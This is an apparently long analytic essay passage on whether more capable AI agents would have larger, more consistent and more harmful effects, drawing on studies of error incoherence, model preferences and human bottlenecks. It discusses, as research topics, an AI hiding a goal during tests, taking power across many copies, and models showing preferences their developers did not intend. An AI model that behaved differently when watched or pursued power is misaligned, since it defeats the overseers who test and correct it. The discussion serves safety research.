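If Worley is right, cleverer rulers with similar power should not do much better. Nobody has good intelligence scores for national leaders, so researchers use education instead. *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) studied more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, using deaths and terminal illnesses in much the same way as Jones and Olken. It found that economies grew faster under more educated leaders.

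Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu challenged this in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016), which compared national leaders, members of the US Congress and Brazilian mayors and found that graduates generally performed no better than other politicians. But education is a poor measure of intelligence, and most leaders in these studies were restrained by courts, parties or voters. Robert Mugabe had several university degrees when his government seized Zimbabwe's commercial farms, and the economy collapsed. On the whole, the evidence slightly favors Shah, but it comes from differences between ordinary humans and is too weak to tell us much about a tenfold increase in intelligence.

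### From dictators to AI agents

Dictators have no added foresight, as Worley conceded, and this is a serious weakness in his analogy. A dictator is more like the friend who can stop time than the friend who becomes ten times smarter. Politics also selects dictators for their ability to seize and hold power, so they are likely to be more ruthless than the people they rule. Developers select AI systems mainly for usefulness. That doesn't guarantee good motives, but it is a different process, and history offers little evidence about its results.

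An AI agent could also avoid some of the ignorance that made the famine so deadly. Seven men could not follow the harvest in every Chinese village, but an AI system could read every report on the day it arrived and adjust the quotas. It would still depend on honest reports. Officials lied to Mao partly out of fear. An AI need not inspire that fear, but people whose income depends on a reported number would still have a reason to distort it. The AI would also lack any relevant knowledge that nobody had recorded, which is the problem Scott describes.

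In other ways an AI agent could be more dangerous than a dictator. Mao needed many officials and farmers to carry out his orders, and some of them hid grain or ignored others who did. An agent that acts through software, or through many copies of itself, doesn't need people's cooperation, so their reluctance would no longer limit the damage. And if it ran every region the same way, there would be no region with a different policy to compare against, which would make it harder to see that something was wrong.

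Whether people can reverse an AI agent's decisions depends mostly on what they allow it to do. Peng could warn Mao but could not stop him. An agent that must get approval for large or irreversible actions is more like a leader with a working legislature, as long as the people who approve its actions understand them and can still refuse.

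## Do human limits also cap what AI agents achieve?

An agent that acts through software doesn't need thousands of obedient officials, but it still depends on people. If their limits hold it back, a much more intelligent agent might have only slightly larger effects, and the third step of Worley's argument would be weak. Four limits could matter:

- AI systems learn from human data, so they may do no better than the people who produced it.
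- People choose the goals.
- People have to understand what an agent produces before they can use it.
- Institutions and physical processes determine how fast anything in the world changes.

It also matters whether these limits hold back harm as much as good.

### Learning from human data

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote. If *p*(*w*) is the probability that a person would write the word *w* next, and *q*(*w*) is the probability the model gives it, training reduces the average penalty

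−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*).

This penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A perfect predictor would therefore write what people write, including their mistakes. If three people in ten solve a certain kind of problem, the predictor would solve it about three times in ten.

A model that imitates people can do somewhat better than most of them if it always gives their most common answer. If 30% of people answer correctly and the rest scatter over dozens of wrong answers, the most common answer is the right one. But if 40% make the same mistake, the model makes it every time, because taking the most common answer removes only the errors that people don't share. And if nobody has ever solved a problem, the model has no solution to copy.

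Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, removes this ceiling. The model attempts many problems, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to the successes more likely. The goal is to maximize the average score, which doesn't depend on how well humans perform. Suppose no human has ever solved a certain type of problem, but a model solves one in a thousand attempts. Ten thousand attempts would give it about ten successes to learn from. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player through this kind of training.

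Mathematics is the clearest test for language models, because a proof that nobody has found can't be in the training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number of pairs to grow barely faster than *n*. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the model found arrangements where the number grows as *n* to the power 1 + *ε*, with *ε* around 10⁻³⁸. A human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

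On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a single unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. It used an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution it found. Still, no person or group had managed anything comparable, and the model could not have done this if human ability capped what models can learn.

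However, programs can check proofs but not whether a school reform or a marriage is going well. Where only people can judge the result, training may stop improving a model once people can no longer tell good work from bad. That limit is probably higher than the limit on imitation, since most people can recognize a better novel than they could write.

Some limits on intelligence are unrelated to training. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance causes most of the remaining error, and that good forecasters are already close to the limit. If they are right, this is a difficulty for Shah's argument. A friend who became ten times as intelligent would get only slightly better at predicting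 politics, though they might get much better at affecting it.

### Choosing the goals

People chose the problems in October. Zvi notes that nobody can yet show that AI is better than humans at proposing conjectures. When OpenAI hosted mathematicians to discuss what superhuman AI would mean for their field, the mathematicians thought their remaining job was to select the right problems, according to Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) makes the same point about computers in general. They invert matrices very quickly, but a person decides which matrix to invert.

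This gives people some control over what an agent works on, but it hardly limits how much the agent can achieve. Someone can take a minute to ask for a proof they could never find themselves. A broad request also leaves most of the choices to the agent. If the owner of an investment fund tells an agent to earn the best return, the agent chooses thousands of smaller goals along the way.

People are not very good at choosing goals, either. Salamon's list of things people don't do automatically starts with asking themselves what they are trying to achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the work is specifying exactly what they want, and they expect such specification to become a larger part of people's jobs. A badly chosen goal limits the good an agent does, because it works on the wrong thing, but doesn't limit the harm.

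### Understanding and using the results

An AI agent may know the right answer and still not help the person using it. Andrew Bean and colleagues showed this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomized study of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and said what the condition might be. Some could consult one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in less than 35% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

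Participants often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion when the chatbot offered several. The chatbots dated from 2024, and a newer one might ask about the missing symptoms. The gap is therefore partly a weakness of the chatbots, which had the medical knowledge but didn't get the necessary facts from patients.

The older evidence on human-AI teams is also discouraging. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was, presumably because people overruled good advice. Nearly all of these experiments used systems much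 weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, adding a person will make the result worse on more and more tasks as AI improves.

AI can also slow skilled workers down. In early 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, studied experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed it was speeding them up (METR, 2026).

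METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI among returning programmers and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. The true gain is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One said working the old way was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial is therefore a poor measure of how much time AI saves, though it suggests that programmers had come to depend on AI within a year.

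People don't always need to understand a result before they use it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people confirmed fairly quickly that the proof passed an automatic checker. Understanding it took longer, and even a shortened version ran to 76,000 lines of code. In the meantime, other mathematicians and AI systems can build on the theorem. The limits of human understanding hold an agent back much less when a machine can check its work and another machine can use it.

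### Institutions and physical processes

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about the pace of change outside the laboratory. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. They compare AI to electric power, which brought factories little benefit for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. They expect AI to take decades too. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

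Caution slows AI's progress further where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Safety also limits how fast AI can learn by trial and error. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours because losing a practice game does no harm, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers had to make each version reasonably safe before trying it on busier roads.

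This argument allows for rapid progress in AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, and much of mathematics can be done without factories, patients or permits, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute their argument.

Economists have a more exact version of the argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so that the tasks in shortest supply, the *weak links*, hold back the total. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of all costs, while nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

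(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Here *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. If *σ* is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value.

| Share of costs that machines take over | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (roughly half of all paid work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
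| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The middle column is like a ten-month project that still takes seven months after AI eliminates three of them. With *σ* at 0.3 the limit is tighter still, and even free, unlimited software would add only about 1% to output. The last row shows how much the results depend on *σ*, which nobody can measure for an economy that doesn't exist yet. All these limits disappear once machines can do every task, so in the model they delay very large effects but don't rule them out.

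Some critics think the delay will be short. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti underestimate how fast automation will happen, and that after 2030 the weak links still limiting the economy will mostly be something other than human labor, possibly energy supply.

In science, the bottleneck would probably move instead of disappearing. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI does nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer, and does it better, faster and more cheaply than people. Progress would then depend on choosing what to study, gathering physical evidence, checking results and having institutions that people trust to decide. So far, laboratories seem to gain less from AI than offices. In polls at a life-sciences conference, described in R&D World's *New survey shows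 just 1% report AI’s value in the wet lab*, 54% of respondents said that teams handling regulatory submissions and reports benefited most from AI. Only 1% reported that it was valuable in the wet lab, where researchers handle chemicals and living cells.

The physical work is slow partly because mistakes can waste so much time and effort. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a scientist who operates on rats said he hesitated to rely on AI for advice because one wrong answer could kill the animal and waste ten hours of surgery and months of training. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far laboratories can automate their experiments. Robots that run experiments on request would help a chemist more than someone studying how a drug affects people over ten years.

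AI research is a useful case because most of it happens on computers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarizes METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic's internal work. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive. If both numbers were right and covered the same period, the overall effect would be the same as if AI had sped up half of the work twelvefold and the other half not at all. The periods differ slightly, and the employees may be exaggerating. But even with some parts of the work holding it back, the rate of progress nearly doubled, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop this from continuing.

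### The incentive to remove people

These limits would matter less if people handed work over to agents, and the best reason to do so is that agents are improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for one kind of programming. People can hand over the monitoring long before the programming, so delegation will probably spread one task at a time.

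Speed is another reason. If an agent needs five minutes for each action and a person needs five minutes to approve it, removing the approval doubles the pace. If a better agent needs only five seconds, removing the approval makes the work 61 times as fast. Approval takes up a larger share of the total time as agents get faster, so a firm that keeps it falls further behind a firm that doesn't. The weak-links model has the same implication, because automating the scarcest task brings the largest gain.

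Narayanan and Kapoor agree that requiring a person to approve every action usually won't last. They think the person either starts approving everything without checking or loses out to a less safe competitor. But they expect people to keep control in other ways, such as audits, automatic shutoffs and limits on what an agent can access, and they think markets will mostly reward this. Waymo, the most cautious of the self-driving companies they discuss, is also the most successful. Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures, and Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its license.

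Self-driving may be unusually favorable to their argument. Everyone can see a crash, and a regulator can take the cars off the road the next day. They acknowledge that companies in many other industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Regulators will find it harder to make companies bear the cost when nobody can tell which agent caused the damage.

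It may also be hard to take control back. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* (Tamkin, 2024) proposes measuring how quickly people lose their skills when they rely on AI, and whether organizations become locked in to particular tools. It also points out that someone who understands every agent in a large group may still not understand what the group is doing. METR's programmers could have gone back to working without AI, but many didn't want to. After ten years of relying on it, some might no longer be able to.

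### Do the limits hold back harm as much as good?

Jones thinks weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can stop the whole chain. This means human limits could change the balance between an agent's benefits and harms, as well as their scale. Suppose a product needs ten steps, and each works 90% of the time. All ten succeed about 35% of the time. Perfecting one step raises this only to 39%, but sabotaging one step lowers it to zero. An AI that is superhuman only at programming might therefore add little to output, yet help a criminal break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

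Many benefits also need people's consent. A new vaccine does nothing until regulators approve it, factories make it, nurses give it and patients agree to take it, whereas a computer virus can do harm without anyone's approval. Some benefits, such as a proof of a theorem, need little cooperation. And some harms need a lot of difficult physical work, as the cult Aum Shinrikyo found when it tried to make biological weapons.

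If human limits hold back gains more than losses, that could supply part of what Worley's fourth step is missing. The ordinary friend in the earlier example succeeds six times in ten, gaining 3 units with each success and losing 2 with each failure. If the friend becomes ten times as powerful, but slow institutions let the gains only double while the losses grow tenfold, the average becomes 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 20 = −4.4. The friend now does harm on average, with the same judgement as before.

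But this asymmetry applies mainly to attackers and agents that act without asking. A well-meaning agent's good and bad ideas usually need the same human cooperation. If it designs a useless drug and a useful one, both go through clinical trials, which should stop only the useless one. This kind of human involvement slows things down, but it also improves the average result by filtering out mistakes. That benefit disappears if, for example, a manager approves every request without reading it, which only adds delay.

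Human slowness also makes harm harder to repair, as it did in China's famine. If an AI finds a flaw in hospital software and writes a fix within minutes, but hospitals take months to install it, an attacker with the same AI has those months to exploit the flaw.

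## Do more intelligent agents pursue goals more consistently?

If people mostly slow AI agents down without limiting what they achieve, the third step of Worley's argument depends on whether smarter agents are more effective. Humans give some reason to doubt this, since they are the most intelligent animals and do only about half of what they intend.

### Do long tasks require steady goals?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued in 2023 that ability and persistence go together. AI systems were then bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares thinks these are more or less the same fact. Something always goes wrong in a long project, and an agent that drops its goal after each setback will rarely finish. One that does finish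 must keep returning to its target, and this is all he means by "wanting". We wouldn't say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an agent has a 1% chance of going off course at each one. If it never recovers, it finishes about 37% of the time. If it corrects nine out of ten lapses, it finishes about 90% of the time. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found similar failures in real agents when it compared repeated attempts at the same tasks by 11 families of leading models. Successful attempts tended to use tools in similar ways, and capable agents often failed because they gradually drifted from that pattern, not because of a single early mistake.

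Soares adds that an agent may pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people want good meals and friends, and they invented contraception. This second claim doesn't follow from the first, and he offers less argument for it.

The first claim seems right about behavior within a task, but it applies less clearly to what an agent does afterwards. An AI agent might spend eight hours repairing a program and then have no further aims. Persistence within a task is enough for Worley's third step, which requires agents to have larger effects, but it doesn't show that they will have lasting goals of their own.

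Grace (2022) had already questioned how goal-directed useful systems need to be in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. A *utility maximizer* always does whatever best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes, given its beliefs, so it has a reason to seize any resource that would help. No physical system can do all the calculations this requires, so real agents, including people, only approximate it. Grace calls them *pseudo-agents*. *Weak pseudo-agents* make some outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about or changing themselves to pursue it better. Her example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of fixed rules about how to move next.

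Grace thinks companies have reasons to want agents, because an agent can work out for itself how to reach an objective. But if strong maximizers cause expensive side effects, customers may prefer systems that maximize less strongly, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. An AI could make plans and forecasts to keep Walmart profitable without ever considering manipulating shoppers' brains with nanotechnology. She concedes that the market would probably still produce more agency than is good for society, because buyers would not bear all of the harm.

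Some researchers expect agents to become more goal-directed on their own, because inconsistent preferences harm the agent and a clever agent would repair them. Grace doubts that the repairs would always work. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it ranks oranges and pears, and decides to value oranges no more than pears. Now it prefers bananas to oranges, but its preferences are still circular. She thinks such failures are probably rarer than successful repairs, though she isn't sure.

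Grace's example of the tidying robot gives Soares's argument considerable support, because Grace doesn't expect the robot to cope reliably with unfamiliar situations, which are common in long tasks. Grace also described a possible future in which customers mostly want systems that turn one input into one output, as chatbots and image generators did in 2022. That hasn't happened, since AI companies now compete to sell agents. The Walmart system is still plausible, however. It could be as persistent as Soares expects and still have limited aims.

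### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents are usually less coherent. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence, and tested it by asking 14 people he knew for their judgements. All had or were working toward a PhD, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

Sohl-Dickstein had four people each list one type of entity: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. One person did two of these jobs, but nobody ranked both qualities, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis. Within each of the four groups, the judges rated the more intelligent entries as less coherent.

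The sample was small, and Sohl-Dickstein himself called the survey a pilot. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, probably because the question combined several ideas. They had to consider how well a single fixed goal explains something's behavior, how well its behavior fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A single fixed goal explains a thermostat's behavior very well, but a thermostat is not a powerful agent. Google is far more powerful than when it had ten employees, yet it probably pursues a wider mix of aims. The judges may also have mistaken complicated aims for confused ones. For example, a crow could be just as coherent as a sea anemone but harder for people to understand.

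Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that a less coherent agent can be more effective. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If capability grows tenfold while this share falls from 80% to 40%, the agent becomes five times as effective. So Worley's third step could still hold even if the hot mess theory is true.

### Measuring consistent and inconsistent errors

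Sohl-Dickstein then helped to test the theory on AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the difference between the model's average result and the right one. *Variance* measures how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. This resembles the split between shared and independent human errors, except that one model makes all the attempts. *Error incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

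error incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose a hospital needs 100 boxes of gloves, and three AI agents each place the order four times:

| Agent | Boxes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108, 112, 108, 112 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| B | 90, 110, 92, 112 | 1 | 101 | 102 | 99% |
| C | 99, 101, 99, 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Agents A and B have almost the same total error, but A reliably orders too much and B is unpredictable. Agent C is by far the best of the three, yet it has the highest error incoherence. This is possible because error incoherence describes the kind of errors that remain, not their size.

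In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it minded being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. For multiple-choice questions they used a probability-based version of the formula, and other versions gave similar results.

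The clearest result was that a model's errors became less coherent as it reasoned longer or took more actions. In one extreme case, when asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained very small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned to pursue the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

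Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In the accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections and replies

Critics on LessWrong objected first to the word "incoherence", which the researchers originally used instead of "error incoherence". People usually call an agent coherent if it pursues its goals effectively. By the researchers' measure, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. A superhuman agent that makes only tiny, random errors is almost completely incoherent. Applying the measure to individual moves would also make a good poker player look incoherent, because good players bluff at random.

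They also accused the paper of selective reporting, because its summary stressed that larger models are often more incoherent, although in most comparisons incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. One of the researchers replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since intelligence and incoherence rose together in two of the three main settings. But those two were the survey and the very small models, which are the least like the AI systems people use. The results for ordinary language models were mixed.

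Models may be less consistent when they reason longer simply because they think longer about harder questions and make more random mistakes on them. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much less consistent with one another, even though they were about as accurate, so differences in difficulty between questions don't fully explain the result. But one critic suggested that long arguments can plausibly lead to a wider range of answers than short ones. If a question has one tempting quick answer and several that take longer to justify, the longer attempts will disagree more, whoever makes them. The experiment can't distinguish this from models making more random mistakes as they reason longer.

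Other critics doubted that the results reveal much about misalignment. A small model that consistently misses the lowest point of a function lacks skill, not the right goal, so its bias is weak evidence of what a capable system would aim for. They also noted that AI companies deliberately train models to work consistently for longer, as one would expect from Soares's argument.

One of the researchers accepted that the term had caused confusion and that parts of the text overstated the implications for superintelligence. The team revised both the paper and the blog post, which now calls the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence inconsistent. But the researcher defended the main idea, arguing that companies try hard to reduce total error but don't particularly try to make the remaining errors random or consistent, so it is worth measuring which kind remains. A hidden goal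 should also show up as bias, because the system would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

This last reply is only partly convincing. A system that hid its goal during tests could make ordinary random mistakes there and behave differently later. Still, if capable models had strong aims that differed from what their developers wanted, at least some of their failures should point in the same direction, so random failures are weak evidence against such aims.

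*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also supports the narrower point that better models don't automatically become more consistent. It treats consistency between repeated runs as separate from capability and recommends measuring the two independently.

### Are the preferences of larger models more consistent?

An agent could make random mistakes and still have stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for these by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, from a list of 500. They assumed that a model gives each outcome a score that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If the scores of *x* and *y* have averages *μ* and standard deviations *σ*, the model should choose *x* with probability

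P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, for example, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

This formula predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences of the kind Grace's fruit lover has. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had scored highest a little over 60% of the time.

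Later tests gave more mixed results. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose, so that the choice had a consequence. When models chose between questions to answer, more capable ones had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67). But some weaker models tended to pick whichever option appeared in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for tasks from real occupations, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers prefer the results for all the models, since choosing by position is inconsistent too. They also found that more capable models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one, a tendency that developers had no obvious reason to want.

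In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test. If a model prefers a modest medical advance to some other outcome, it should also prefer a bigger advance to that outcome. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the statement as the statement became more attractive. Models passed 59.5% of comparisons on average.

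| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason made all three models more consistent, but the largest model was not the most consistent. The test is strict because it counts one small dip in seven steps as a failure, and most of the models' choices moved in the right direction. It can also be too easy to pass, since a model that chooses an option equally often at every step passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, perhaps partly because its choices did not change much as the statements improved.

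Models are also inconsistent when they put numbers on preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate, for example, how much a person would pay for a flight, a hotel or an apartment. No single set of preferences could reproduce the answers. The models were judging somebody else's wishes, so the answers don't show what the models themselves prefer, but an agent that shops for people would rely on such judgements. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), earlier studies found that models' answers to questionnaires designed for people changed with the language of the prompt and the order of the questions.

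Even consistent preferences may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models' choices were predictable, with 94.4% accuracy on held-out pairs. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. If these preferences affected effort, the models should have produced better work for outcomes they ranked highly. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work for highly ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

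The models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't indifferent to every outcome, but their rankings of outcomes did not function as goals. On present evidence, more capable models choose more consistently between simple options, and instructions affect their work much more than their own preferences do. This fits Grace's picture of agents with limited aims, though a short writing task would not reveal goals that matter only in long, unsupervised work.

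### When inconsistency limits harm

Worley's third step therefore looks broadly right, but for a different reason. Capable agents have larger effects because they complete longer tasks, not because they are single-minded, and this holds even if their remaining failures are erratic. The recent progress of OpenAI's research agents, for example, did not require them to have stable goals of their own.

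Erratic failures make some disasters less likely. To take power from humans, an AI would probably have to pursue the same goal through many steps and across many copies, which is difficult if its goals keep changing. Sohl-Dickstein adds that inconsistent behavior is visible throughout development, whereas a system that consistently pursues a wrong goal may look cooperative until that goal conflicts with people's interests.

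Some of an agent's random errors cancel out, as some human errors do. If agent B orders too many gloves one month and too few the next, the hospital can use the surplus. But an agent that wrongly deletes patient records once in 10,000 tasks will do it about 100 times in a million, and its successful tasks won't restore those records.

Mistakes are easier to prevent when they are random. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. They consider this impractical for many real actions because nobody can undo and repeat them. But people could ask several copies of a model to approve an action before it happens. If each copy wrongly approves a deletion 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three of three copies will approve it only once in 8,000 cases. Asking more copies doesn't help if they all approve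 it because of the same false belief.

Training can produce this kind of shared error. In most of these experiments, the models' training target matched the researchers' target, as far as the researchers could tell. Hägele and colleagues worry about cases where the two targets differ, because greater capability would then reduce the other errors toward zero and leave the difference between what developers trained for and what they wanted. If training had rewarded agent A for ordering 110 boxes of gloves when the hospital needed 100, A's orders would settle at exactly 110 as it improved, and all of its remaining error would be bias.

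## Do more capable agents make fewer mistakes, and are the remaining ones worse?

If an agent hardly ever makes errors, it matters less whether they are random or systematic. Shah and colleagues see greater capability as a major way to reduce mistakes, but they accept that a more agentic system can do more harm with each one. The net effect depends on whether the number of mistakes falls faster than the harm from each one rises. AI companies published some evidence about both in 2026.

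### Mistakes at the edge of ability

An agent may never stop making mistakes, because it moves on to harder tasks as it improves. A student who masters algebra starts calculus and gets answers wrong again. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of the tasks it knows well and 30% of the tasks at the edge of its ability. If its work is split evenly between the two, it fails at 15.5% of its tasks. A year later it has mastered the tasks it used to find hard, but if people replace them with equally many new tasks that are just as hard for it, its failure rate is still 15.5% even though it has become more capable.

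Many of these failures are harmless. OpenAI's mathematics model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, but those failures wasted little more than computing time. Working at the edge of one's ability is dangerous when the attempt itself can do damage, as in surgery.

The worry about superintelligent agents is that some of their attempts would be of this kind. People mostly learn to do new things by trying and failing. Books pass on what others have learned, so they can't explain how to do something nobody has done. A well-meaning agent that experimented with unfamiliar physics could therefore cause a disaster by accident, and humans might not understand the experiment well enough to object.

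An agent could avoid some mistakes by rehearsing its plans in simulations, as engineers already do with car crashes, and some people expect this to make mistakes almost disappear above a certain level of intelligence. A good simulation can need surprisingly little data. Every water molecule follows the same rules, so an agent that worked out those rules from a few experiments could predict how huge numbers of them would behave together. Simulation works less well for people, who differ from each other and react to what they expect the agent to do. An agent also can't fully simulate a more intelligent successor without, in effect, building it. It could refuse to attempt anything it can't predict, but people would then lose some of the benefits they wanted it for.

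### Adding up the harm

An agent's expected harm over a year is

expected harm = error rate × number of actions × harm per error.

If an agent's error rate drops from 10% to 1%, total harm falls unless the number of tasks multiplied by the average damage per error grows at least tenfold. Total harm would rise, for example, if people gave the agent five times as many tasks and each error did more than twice as much damage. In general, the break-even growth factor is the old error rate divided by the new one.

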